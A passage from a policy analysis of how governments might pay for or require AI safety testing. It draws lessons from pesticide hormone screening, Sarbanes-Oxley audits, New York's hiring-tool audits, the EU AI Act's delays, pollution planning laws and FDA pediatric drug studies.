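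The IRS could at least concentrate on the most doubtful claims. Its *Audit guidelines on the application of the process of experimentation* sort software activities into high, moderate and low risk, according to how often they fail to count as research. A similar list for a safety credit might put trials of whether a model helps novices with biological weapons in the low-risk group, test attacks on a customer product in the middle, and general accuracy tests in the high-risk group. Companies would learn to use the low-risk descriptions, so the IRS would need to check some of those claims too.

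Broad starting categories make it harder to tell safety testing from ordinary development. Narotzki describes the categories in the 2025 draft as verifiable, which is true for some spending. An auditor can check that a company employed an interpretability team and paid its wages. But the same team might spend half its time working out why a model writes poor code, which is ordinary development. The draft concedes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and could need extensive retraining or outside help.

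### Letting a technical agency decide

Tax authorities often avoid technical questions by relying on someone else's answer. If a company has a patent (other than a design patent), the IRS accepts it as conclusive evidence that the company discovered technological information intended to remove uncertainty about a product. The company still has to pass the other tests for the research credit, and it can qualify without a patent.

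The rules for medicines rely on the Food and Drug Administration. Clinical trials of a drug that is already approved and ready for sale can still count as research if they are meant to establish a new use or form of the drug, which counts as new only if it needs the agency's approval. AI has no equivalent, so a developer largely decides for itself when an update becomes a new model.

A tax credit for sustainable aviation fuel, which expired at the end of 2024, required claimants to have a certificate from an unrelated party showing that the fuel met the requirements of an international carbon scheme or similar rules, so the IRS didn't need to understand fuel chemistry or trace the supply chain.

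CAISI, the federal testing centre, could do this job for AI, but it would have to judge individual claims as well as advise on definitions. The information it needed would depend on what it was certifying.

A tax credit for buyers would require CAISI to certify that a model was safe, and CAISI would need a fully agreed method to do that. The fuel certifiers had a published scheme to work from. The 2025 draft would have relied on standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the International Organization for Standardization, but a standard for managing risk doesn't show how likely a particular model is to cause a catastrophe.

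CAISI could instead certify testing methods, and developers would earn the credit for using any certified method. This would be simple for the IRS to administer. But a new method would be hard to certify because it has no track record, so the credit would mostly pay for existing tests. That would undermine the argument that a credit can support the search for better methods.

A looser alternative is to certify the plan for a test. Before starting, the developer would name the risk, explain how the test might detect it, and say which results would lead it to change the model or its safeguards. Reviewers would approve any serious attempt, as a research funder does, without needing to know the test's error rate. A developer also couldn't search its development budget at the end of the year for projects that sounded like safety work.

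Reviewers would still need grounds for refusing some plans. For example, a reviewer who thinks cyber evaluations should run without safeguards might reject a plan to test how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Certification therefore leaves a milder dispute about methods, since the experts must agree on which tests are worth trying but not on which one is right.

The cost of reviewing plans should be manageable. If five developers each submitted 40 plans a year and each review cost $25,000, the total would be $5 million. That is half of what Congress allotted to CAISI for 2026, so CAISI would need extra money. Its role would also become more awkward, because it would judge the tax claims of companies that now give it access to their models voluntarily.

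A government could avoid most of these judgements by limiting the credit to fees for outside evaluators. The contract would set the price and describe the test, and the IRS could check the claim with the evaluator. Developers would find it harder to pass off their own product research as safety testing. They could still hire an evaluator to do ordinary product testing, so the contract would have to name the risk that the test addresses. They would also receive no credit for the work of their own safety staff, who do much of the testing now.

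## What happened when testing was required before the method existed

A regulator that enforces a duty to test and a tax office that pays for testing both need someone to decide what counts as a test. Legislators have sometimes imposed the duty and left the method for later, as they did for hormone-disrupting chemicals, company accounts, hiring software and, in Europe, high-risk uses of AI. Several American states also required factories to write plans for cutting pollution without prescribing how, and pollution fell for some years.

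### Thirteen years to the first test order

In August 1996 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen all pesticides for effects like those of the hormone estrogen. Small disturbances to the hormone system can do lasting harm, especially during pregnancy. The EPA had to start by August 1999 and use validated tests, meaning tests that had proved reliable and relevant to the effect being tested for, but it didn't yet have a set of them.

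On the advice of a committee that included industry and environmental groups, the EPA planned two tiers of testing and added two more hormone systems, androgen and thyroid. The first tier would flag chemicals that might interact with any of these hormones. The second would test whether a flagged chemical did harm, and at what dose.

To validate a test, the EPA had to write a procedure, refine it in one laboratory, check that it gave reliable results in other laboratories, and have the work independently reviewed. It expected the laboratory stages to take at most two years. Validating the first tier of tests took ten years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011).

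The EPA struggled, for example, to validate the test for chemicals that bind to the body's estrogen receptors. It first hoped to use existing data, but an expert panel found the data insufficient and recommended a study in several laboratories. Some laboratories then failed to produce reasonable results, equipment broke down, and contract problems arose. The agency pushed back the completion date in nine of eleven progress updates, by 54 months in total. A manager told the inspectors that staff hadn't understood how hard validation would be until years after they had agreed to the deadlines.

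Those deadlines came from a lawsuit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued when the EPA missed the 1999 date, and in a 2001 settlement the agency agreed to use its best efforts to validate nearly all the first-tier tests by the end of 2003. It finished in October 2009. By then the programme had received $86.6 million, and the EPA had not ordered any tests under it. The agency then sent 758 orders to companies that made or imported 67 chemicals.

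The problem continued after the tests existed. Fifteen of the 67 chemicals dropped out because companies cancelled or discontinued them. In 2015 the EPA published results for the other 52 and recommended second-tier tests for 18. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) found that six years later the agency had ordered human health studies for at most two of the 18, and no wildlife studies. The agency had also drawn up a second list of 109 chemicals but had issued no test orders for them, although Congress wanted 25 a year. The 52 chemicals it had screened were equivalent to about 4% of the pesticides registered in 2020.

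This second delay had little to do with missing methods. Staff told the inspectors that earlier leaders had instructed them to act as if the programme had been cut from the budget, although Congress was still funding it. In 2021 the programme had $7.5 million, enough for at least seven full-time staff, but it had only about four.

The agency also changed how it judged the first-tier results after it had seen them. It applied the new approach only to the 17 pesticides for which its scientists had recommended wildlife studies, not to the other 35, and concluded in draft that none of the 17 needed the studies. The EPA Office of Inspector General warned that this could look biased. An AI regulator that changed a threshold after seeing a model's score would raise the same suspicion, even if the new threshold were better.

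The programme is still running. After another lawsuit, settled in December 2024, the agency demanded data on 24 high-priority pesticides, as EPA (2025) announced. In the announcement, it attributed the long delay partly to a lack of fast, cheap tests and partly to weak support from earlier leaders and repeated presidential proposals to end the programme's funding. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* covers more than 200 lower-priority pesticides and lists one data demand by the end of March 2026, though some of the others may not need more data. In August 2026, thirty years after the law passed, EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* page still had a heading about "rebuilding" the programme.

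The public had some protection in the meantime. By September 2009 the EPA had used its ordinary pesticide powers to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of their effects on hormones. But the 1996 law itself achieved little for a long time, because it required validated tests and did not provide for using rough ones until the validated ones were ready.

In practice, the EPA developed the tests before requiring them under the mandate. It planned for this to take two years, but it took ten. If an AI regulator were wrong by the same factor, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would become seven and a half years. AI evaluators may be quicker because they don't have to breed animals and wait for them to grow. But AI models, unlike hormones, change while laboratories are validating a test.

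### An expensive start for Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress took less care over the method when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act requires the managers of a listed company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. A control might be a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also send it. The company's outside auditor must then report on the managers' assessment.

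The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, issued its rules in June 2003. Managers could use an existing framework to judge controls, but auditors had only interim standards for their part. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, was responsible for writing permanent ones and produced its first full standard for these audits in 2004, the same year larger companies had to start complying.

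The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) predicted that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year. This excluded the auditor's fee, because the Board had not yet written the standard that would determine how much work auditors did. The SEC had already raised its forecast after complaints, including one from Intel that the original estimate of the time needed was too low by a factor of at least 100.

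The SEC Office of Economic Analysis' *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (2009) reports a later survey in which companies that had to obtain the auditor's report had average costs of $2.87 million a year before a 2007 reform. That is more than 30 times the forecast, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey figure includes about $820,000 in audit fees and comes mostly from larger companies.

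The comparison is fairer for small companies, because most of them had to do only the managers' part. In 2003 the SEC expected companies with less than $100 million in revenue to spend about 100 hours a year on it, or roughly $22,500 at the commission's hourly rates. Its assumptions imply about twice that in the first year. Most small companies had to start at the end of 2007, and the median cost they reported around then was $162,000, between three and four times the first-year forecast. The comparison is still rough, because the survey defined small companies by the value of their publicly traded shares rather than by revenue.

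Some of the extra cost was for work that companies should already have been doing. The law had required them to maintain adequate accounting controls since the 1970s, but section 404 made them show that the controls worked. The SEC Office of Economic Analysis calls this spending "deferred maintenance". A testing mandate for AI could look expensive for the same reason if a developer had neglected tests it had promised to run.

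### The 2007 revision and the benefits

Companies complained so much about the cost that the SEC and the Board rewrote the method in 2007, though the duty in the Act stayed the same. The SEC told managers to focus on the controls that mattered most for avoiding a serious error in the accounts. The Board replaced its 2004 standard with one that let auditors drop unnecessary procedures, do less at smaller companies and rely more on checks others had already made.

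Average costs for companies with both duties then fell by 19%, to $2.33 million. Practice explains some of this, since costs also tended to fall the longer a company had been complying. Companies new to the auditor's report help separate the effect of practice from that of the new standard. Research by Kinney and Shepardson, cited by the SEC Office of Economic Analysis, found that these companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006, but by only 54% in 2007, when the new standard applied. That drop is too sudden to be only the result of auditors getting better at the job. However, the SEC's own survey found no statistically significant fall in the average total cost for first-time companies.

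The cheaper method doesn't seem to have been noticeably worse. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other people who rely on company accounts, and most said the benefits hadn't changed much over time. In the survey of companies, 73% of executives said section 404 had improved their internal controls, and 48% said it had made them better at preventing and detecting fraud. But most of those who answered an optional question thought the costs outweighed the benefits. All of these are opinions, and executives had an interest in looser rules.

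Auditors had the opposite interest. In 2011 another SEC study recommended keeping the auditor's report for companies worth between $75 million and $250 million. In a statement carried by the accounting news site Going Concern, the auditors' trade body welcomed the study's findings that costs had fallen and that financial reporting was more reliable when an auditor was involved. According to the law firm Cooley, the study also recommended that the Board publish what its inspectors learned about these audits so that other auditors could improve their work.

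Independent researchers have found both benefits and costs. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used the size limit that determined which companies had to comply. He found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously but lowered the market value of small companies overall. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempting small companies from the auditor's report saved them $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that companies lost about $719 million in earnings because some wrongly reported that their controls were sound and so didn't fix them.

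The audits also missed many weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weakness beforehand. They could identify these failures only because the accounting errors eventually came to light. If an AI evaluation misses a dangerous ability, nobody may find out until someone uses it.

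Small companies got repeated extensions. The SEC originally wanted them to comply from April 2005, but they didn't have to make the managers' assessment until the end of 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently excused most of them from the auditor's report. Even so, larger companies were complying within about two years of the Act, and regulators had replaced a badly designed method within five years, which is less time than the EPA took to validate its first test.

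### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to work out the details of the audit. The law took effect in January 2023, but the department postponed enforcement twice, finally to July, while it finished the rules.

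Under the method it chose, the auditor works out how often the tool selects people in each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules don't cover age or disability, and they set no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues describe how 155 student investigators searched for the results as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. They found audits for fewer than 5% of the employers, but this isn't a compliance rate because the law lets employers judge whether it applies to them.

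The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the department defined this narrowly. The tool's output has to be the only factor, count for more than any other, or overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. So when an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

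Employers also have a reason to interpret the law in their own favour. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue. The city's fine for a first violation is at most $500. Fines can build up daily, but only once the city has found the employer. As in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the duty to publish discourages testing, and here employers can also easily avoid that duty through how they interpret the law.

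The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two about these tools in about two years. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them, and when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters failed to reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

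With so few public audits, nobody can say much about the law's total cost or whether it has reduced bias. It probably cost most employers little, because most published nothing. Unlike the EPA, the city quickly settled on a method, and it was cheap to apply, but the law was weak in determining who had to use it.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which are either used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring or part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must test them against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and show that they are accurate and robust enough for their purpose. The Act doesn't specify how accurate they must be.

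The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to supply the detail in official standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the main rules were due to start in August 2026, but the two bodies missed that deadline.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. It argued that companies would face needless costs and uncertainty if they had to comply without standards or guidance, and pointed out that many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Under its plan, the duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting material was ready, or on a fixed date if that came sooner.

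The European Parliament and the member states preferred to use only fixed dates. The amendment adopted in 2026 delays the rules for uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Fixed dates are probably the better choice. They give companies certainty and prevent slow work on standards from automatically postponing the duty, as slow validation did at the EPA. But legislators who have moved a date once can move it again, and companies that expect this have less reason to prepare. Companies that help write the standards would also gain from finishing late if they thought another delay would follow.

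The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it may never have to.

Nobody knows yet what the rules will cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The experience with section 404 is a reason to treat those figures cautiously, because the Commission also made its forecast before anyone had written the standards.

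Under the same Act, the duties for general-purpose models did begin on time, in August 2025, a few weeks after independent experts had finished the code of practice. The Commission could not fine developers until a year later, which eased the pressure. The code also leaves so much to each developer that the experts could finish it without settling the questions about accuracy and robustness that held up the high-risk standards.

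### Planning laws that cut pollution for a while

The code of practice is close to a process mandate. There is no good evidence yet on whether such mandates work for AI, but they have worked at least partly for pollution.

In the early 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. A factory typically had to trace where it used each chemical, look for ways to reduce it, and set goals. The state didn't tell the factory which technique to use, and generally didn't require it to carry out the plan.

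Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) tested whether these laws had an effect. She followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states that adopted a planning law with changes in states that didn't. The comparison removes the effect of anything that reduced pollution everywhere, such as new federal rules or cleaner technology. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source.

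Bennear found that the effect had faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Factories may have found the cheap improvements in their first plans and had little left to add, or they may have started to treat planning as paperwork. If the first explanation is right, the early gains could still be permanent, with the other states catching up later. An AI developer's first serious testing plan might also uncover easy fixes, but its models keep changing, so new faults would keep appearing. Treating planning as paperwork would therefore be a bigger problem for an AI developer than for a paint factory.

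The size of the effect is also uncertain. Bennear used a federal inventory of releases that factories report themselves, and a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. A plant that falls just below the limit disappears from the data even if it still pollutes. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases there. If the same share applied to the 30% effect, the true figure would be about 18%, but this is only an illustration because plants in the comparison states faced the same limits.

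Two features of the pollution laws would be hard to copy for AI. First, factories often saved money by wasting fewer chemicals, so a plan could pay for itself, whereas an AI developer saves much less by discovering that its model could help someone make a weapon. Second, researchers could check, though imperfectly, whether the plans worked by counting pounds of chemicals. Nobody publishes an equivalent annual figure for catastrophic AI risk, so a legislature might not notice when developers' plans stopped working.

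Section 404 gives some further support for process mandates. Managers choose most of their own controls, and the auditor checks whether they work, much as an AI auditor might check a developer's safety procedures. The evidence of benefits is stronger where an auditor checks the managers' claims, which is a reason to combine a process mandate with outside review.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the five cases on who had to produce the method, whether companies could decide that the rule didn't apply to them, and how the rule changed.

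| Rule | Who had to produce the method | Could companies exempt themselves? | How the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide screening | The EPA, with its own funding | No, the EPA chose the chemicals | Slowly, under pressure from lawsuits and Congress |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | A new board, funded by a levy | No, the rules set the limits | New audit standard within about three years |
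| New York's hiring audits | A city department | Yes, by how they described their use of the tool | Two delays before enforcement |
| EU high-risk rules | Outside standards bodies | In some cases, with a written assessment | New legislation to move the dates |
| State pollution planning | Each factory | Only by using less of a chemical | Factories revised their own plans |

**Responsibility for the method.** The accounting board had its own funding from a levy on listed companies, and setting audit standards was one of its main jobs. The EPA also had money and a legal duty, but its leaders could neglect the programme for years before anyone forced them to act. In Europe, the Commission depended on outside bodies that it could not order to work faster, although the Act lets it write its own specifications if standards do not appear.

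Funding is also a concern for AI testing. The EPA programme received an average of about $7.9 million a year while it spent a decade validating 11 tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has up to $10 million for 2026, and it also has to test new models as they arrive. Software tests may be cheaper to develop, but if Congress required the centre to produce agreed methods on that budget, it would be taking the same risk that turned out badly at the EPA.

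**Exemptions.** Section 404 applies to a company because its shares are publicly traded, which anyone can check, and investors notice if a report is missing. Whether the New York law applies depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which only the employer knows. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power are closer to Section 404's test, though computing power is harder to check from outside.

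A self-declared exemption does less damage if the company has to declare it publicly. Under the AI Act, a company that decides its system isn't really high-risk must write down its reasons and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping the registration in 2025, but the member states wanted to keep it. New York could have required employers to publish a one-line statement that they used a hiring tool but considered it exempt. Many of the 373 blanks in the students' search would then have been claims that someone could check. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness in its exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. A public record of their searches would make the exception harder to abuse.

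**Revision.** The accounting board could replace its expensive first standard with the SEC's approval, without asking Congress to change the Act, which limited the harm that standard did. The EPA had to validate each new test before using it, and the EU needed new legislation just to change a date. For AI, this favours putting the duty to test in a statute and the tests themselves in rules that a regulator can replace. The EPA's treatment of the 17 pesticides shows the danger of this flexibility, so a regulator should have to explain any change publicly and apply it to every model, including those that have already passed.

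These are only five cases, and they differ in other ways that could matter more. The most important difference may be how close the method was to being ready when the duty began. Auditors had been examining companies' internal controls for decades before 2002, so the Board was extending an existing skill, while the EPA was trying to build a new set of laboratory tests. AI evaluators already have workable, if disputed, cyber exercises, and a government could reasonably require those now and revise them as section 404's regulators did. Evaluators agree on much less about testing for biological weapons, so an early duty to run one particular test could turn out as the pesticide programme did, and a process mandate looks safer.

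## Where firms have faced both payment and obligation

In the cases above, companies had to comply largely at their own expense. American drug companies, by contrast, have faced both a reward and a duty for more than twenty years. They can earn six extra months without generic competition by testing a medicine in children, and the law requires such tests for many new medicines.

The original problem with children's medicines was much like the one with AI safety testing. Companies tested most new medicines only in adults, and doctors then prescribed them to children based on experience or adult results. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) note in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* that this can lead to wrong doses, ineffective treatment and more side effects. A company that already sold a medicine to adults had little to gain from a separate trial in children,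 which might also produce unfavorable results.

### Six extra months

Congress created the reward in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*, the FDA sends the company a written request for particular studies, with a deadline. The company has 180 days to accept or decline. If it accepts, it runs the studies and submits reports, which the FDA has 180 days to accept or reject. The FDA may consider only whether the studies fairly respond to the request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules, so a company can earn the full reward even if its medicine fails in children.

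The reward adds six months to the patents and other protections that keep generic versions off the market. It also covers sales to adults, which usually bring in most of the money. The FDA must make its decision at least nine months before the protection runs out, so a company that starts late can complete all the work and still not get the extra six months.

The company can't hide a bad result, because the FDA must order it to describe the findings on the medicine's label even if they are negative or inconclusive, and must publish its own reviews of the studies. In the earlier example based on Polinsky and Shavell's work, a developer gave up a 25% tax credit to avoid publishing a bad test result. Six months of sales can be worth enough for a company to accept that risk.

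KEI, an advocacy group that criticises the scheme's cost, calls the reward unusual because companies receive it "regardless of the outcome of the research" (KEI, 2023). This is a strength for safety testing, because a reward only for good results would lead companies to choose tests they expected to pass.

### Who decides what to study

The FDA issues the request, but the company usually makes the first proposal. According to FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress, the agency received 170 proposals between July 2017 and June 2020 and issued 48 requests. It issued 21 of these after a single proposal and the other 27 after two or more. The average time from first proposal to request was 261 days, and the longest was 851. The agency later amended a third of the requests.

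Clinical trials are a mature science and the FDA has plenty of experience with them, yet settling what a company should study still took almost nine months on average. An AI regulator that negotiated each test this way could easily finish after the model's release.

Companies accepted 92 of the 96 requests that the FDA issued between July 2015 and June 2020. But companies that disliked the FDA's terms could drop out before it issued a request, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that the reward could persuade companies to run any study the FDA wanted. The four refusals are more informative. Companies objected to the design of the studies, to extra studies the law didn't require, to having too little time before their protection expired, and to studies they thought they might not be able to complete.

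### The duty to test

The FDA first required testing in a rule of December 1998. A federal court struck the rule down in October 2002 because the agency had exceeded its powers (Karst 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). Congress then wrote the requirement into law with the Pediatric Research Equity Act of December 2003.

The duty applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, or for a new use, form, dosing schedule or way of taking a medicine. Medicines for rare diseases are exempt, apart from some cancer drugs. The company proposes a plan for studies in children and negotiates it with the FDA. *The Pediatric Research Equity Act* (2017) explains that the studies are normally due before approval, but the company can ask the FDA to postpone or waive them.

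The two laws overlap. A written request from the FDA can include studies that the law already requires, so a company can earn six months of extra protection for work it had to do anyway. A request can also include studies that the law doesn't require. In a transcript of a public meeting, FDA staff explain that they can ask for studies of rare-disease drugs and of uses that the company isn't pursuing in adults. If a company declines a request for a medicine already on the market, the FDA can in some cases order the studies.

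Until 2026, the penalties for breaching the duty were weak. If a company missed its deadline, the FDA sent it a letter and published the letter with the company's reply. The agency could also treat the medicine as "misbranded" and seek a court order or seize supplies, but it could not seek fines or withdraw the medicine's approval. Seizing a medicine that adults rely on would be hard to justify, so in practice the main penalty was the embarrassment of a published letter.

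A law signed on 3 February 2026 added financial and criminal penalties, but only for companies that have shown a lack of due diligence. The FDA must first send a letter, wait 45 days for a reply and consider any reply it receives. The agency still can't withdraw approval. The new powers are less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether they will speed up the studies.

### Half the required studies

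McGonigle and colleagues followed 166 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023 and that companies had to study in children after approval. Companies should have finished 222 of these studies by the end of 2024. They had finished 122, or 55%, and only 54 by the original deadline. More than half of the 222 had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. According to its report to Congress, the FDA granted about 70% of the extension requests it decided between 2015 and mid-2020.

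Performance doesn't seem to have improved. An earlier paper on medicines approved between 2007 and 2014 found that companies had finished about a third of the required studies after roughly seven years. The newer figure is higher partly because it was measured longer after approval. Five years after approval, companies had finished about a quarter of the studies in both the earlier and newer groups.

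Drug firms completed 71% of studies of how a child's body processes a drug, but only 47% of the harder studies of whether the drug works. A legal duty to run several AI tests could have a similar result, with firms finishing quick benchmarks on time and difficult experiments years late.

By the end of 2024, 64 of the 117 medicines with studies due had new information about children on their labels. Approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label, while findings that a medicine was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. Only seven medicines were in the second group, and the public data don't include reasons for the delays, so the difference may not come from companies stalling. But the delay means doctors could keep prescribing those medicines for years without a warning on the label.

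The FDA rarely used even its weak powers. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) examined 137 required studies for medicines approved between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 65 were delayed, and the FDA sent letters about nine. Companies later finished two of the nine, and the other seven were still late after a median of about four years. The law didn't allow the FDA to send a letter until the final deadline had passed, even when it could see much earlier that a study was behind schedule.

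### Before or after release

The missed deadlines are probably due largely to timing. Before approval, a company that wants to sell its medicine has a strong reason to finish any study the FDA requires. After approval, it already has the sales, and the study only adds costs.

European evidence fits this explanation. The EU also requires companies to test medicines in children. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* covers medicines authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, companies had finished 38% of the required studies. Studies planned to finish after the medicine went on sale were 89% less likely to be complete than those planned to finish before.

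Some of that gap must have other causes. Companies may have postponed the hardest studies, and those planned for later had less time to finish. McGonigle and colleagues add that families have little reason to join a trial once a doctor can prescribe the medicine. AI testers don't have that problem, because they can run most evaluations on a released model without recruiting anyone. But a developer with a popular product would have as much reason as a drug company to put off an awkward test, which is an argument for making at least the most important tests a condition of release.

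Karst, a food and drug lawyer, presents the companies' objection that the studies are difficult and expensive, and that the duty to do them can make a profitable product worthless because it remains even if the medicine sells badly. He also suggests that a company could escape the duty by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product, since generics are exempt, and then asking the FDA to withdraw approval of the original. He knows of no company that has done this. AI developers could use a similar workaround if a law exempted copies or minor variants of existing models.

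### What the reward bought

Between 2002 and 2023, 254 medicines earned the six months, according to *Study finds substantial revenues for cancer drugs*, an article from the news service of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. An earlier RAPS article describes an analysis of 54 medicines that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. Their makers ran 141 trials with 20,240 children. At least one study showed safety and effectiveness in children for 31 of the 54 medicines, and 29 gained approval for a wider age range.

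The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that about 87% of the medicines that had earned the six-month reward had new labels as a result. This figure isn't comparable to the 55% under the duty, which includes companies that never finished their studies. A company earns the reward only after finishing, so the 87% leaves out every company that declined or gave up.

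The effects of the two laws are also hard to separate. The FDA credits both laws for most of the more than 900 medicines that now have new information about children on their labels, including 281 products relabelled between July 2015 and June 2020. Some companies were collecting the reward for studies they had to do anyway. McGonigle and colleagues don't separate those companies from the ones that had a duty but no reward. Comparing the two groups would help show whether payment makes a duty work better.

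### Following the sales

The reward's main weakness is that its value depends on how well the medicine sells, not on what the study costs or how many children need the medicine. In an invented example, one medicine earns $400 million a year in profit, another earns $20 million, and generic competitors would take three-quarters of each. Six more months of protection would be worth $150 million to the first company and $7.5 million to the second. If a trial in children costs $35 million, the first company gains $115 million by running it and the second loses $27.5 million, even if ten times as many children take the second medicine.

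Actual returns have varied at least as widely. In a sample of medicines that earned the reward in the early 2000s, the net return ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. At best, a company made almost $74 for every dollar it spent on the studies.

The reward also led companies to study the wrong medicines. *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, a 2016 conference version of Olson and Yin's *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy* (2018), found that medicines with higher American sales were more likely to earn the six months, while the number of children with the disease made no significant difference. The FDA's choice of which studies to request didn't correct the imbalance.

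The conference version reports that a 10% rise in sales increased the probability of earning the reward by 76%, which is hard to believe. If that effect compounded, a medicine with twice the sales would be about 60 times as likely to earn it. The direction of the effect is more credible, since one would expect it given the size of the reward.

A tax credit would avoid this distortion because it is based on the cost of the test. At 25%, each company in the example would receive $8.75 million for its $35 million trial. But the second company would still lose more than $26 million, so it would run the trial only if the law required it. Fully funding both trials with grants would cost $70 million, less than half of what the six months are worth to the first company alone. Patients and insurers pay for the six months through higher prices, so the cost never appears in the government's budget,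 which may help explain why the scheme has survived.

Through a National Institutes of Health programme, the United States pays directly for some studies of older medicines whose patents have expired, because six more months of protection are worth nothing to their makers. The programme led to new labels for three medicines between 2002 and 2016 and seven more in the next five years. The House version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* set its funding at $25 million a year for 2026 to 2028. The 141 company trials cost an average of about $35 million each, so at that price the programme could not pay for even one new trial a year, though publicly funded trials may be cheaper.

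### What carries over to AI

AI developers have no comparable monopoly for a government to extend, because frontier developers already compete with one another. Generic makers can sell the same drug once its patent expires, so delaying them by six months has a fairly predictable value. Congress could offer AI developers a different reward, such as priority in federal purchasing, which Arbel proposes. But this would also be worth most to the developers with the most to sell, whether or not their models most needed testing.

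The prize's value wouldn't be tied to the cost of the test, so it could be large enough to compensate a developer for a delayed release, which a 25% research credit on testing costs can't do. If it paid only after the developer had completed the work, as the FDA's scheme does, a developer also couldn't collect the money by relabelling its payroll as testing costs.

The FDA can specify a study's age groups, the form of the medicine and the deadline, and scientists broadly agree on what a sound trial looks like. An AI regulator could be as specific about some cyber evaluations, but perhaps not about biological weapons evaluations. If a request is vague, a reward for studies that "fairly respond" to it would go to almost any study.

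A medicine also stays the same while the company studies it, so a result that arrives eight years late still helps children who take the drug afterward. The average extension of 2.9 years would probably outlast the commercial life of an AI model, so a late result would help only if the developer's newer models had the same fault. Weak deadlines would therefore do more damage in an AI law than they have for medicines.

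### Energy audits and what companies do with the results

Even a test done on time achieves little if the company ignores the result. Governments have more evidence on this from energy audits, in which an engineer inspects a factory or office and recommends ways to save energy.

The EU's 2012 Energy Efficiency Directive required large companies to have an energy audit at least every four years. Governments had to encourage smaller companies to have one and could help pay for it. This division fits the research on tax relief, which finds that small companies respond much more to subsidies. A government could treat AI developers the same way, with compulsory tests for frontier companies and free ones for smaller developers. In 2023 the EU changed the main criterion for compulsory audits from a company's size to its energy use. An AI law might similarly base its requirements on what a model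 can do instead of on its developer's revenue.

The United States has long offered small and medium-sized factories free assessments by university engineers through its Industrial Assessment Centers. *Information Programs for Technology Adoption* (2004), by Soren Anderson and Richard Newell, found that factories carried out about half of the recommended projects. They were more likely to adopt projects that were cheap and paid for themselves quickly, and typically wanted their money back within one to two years.

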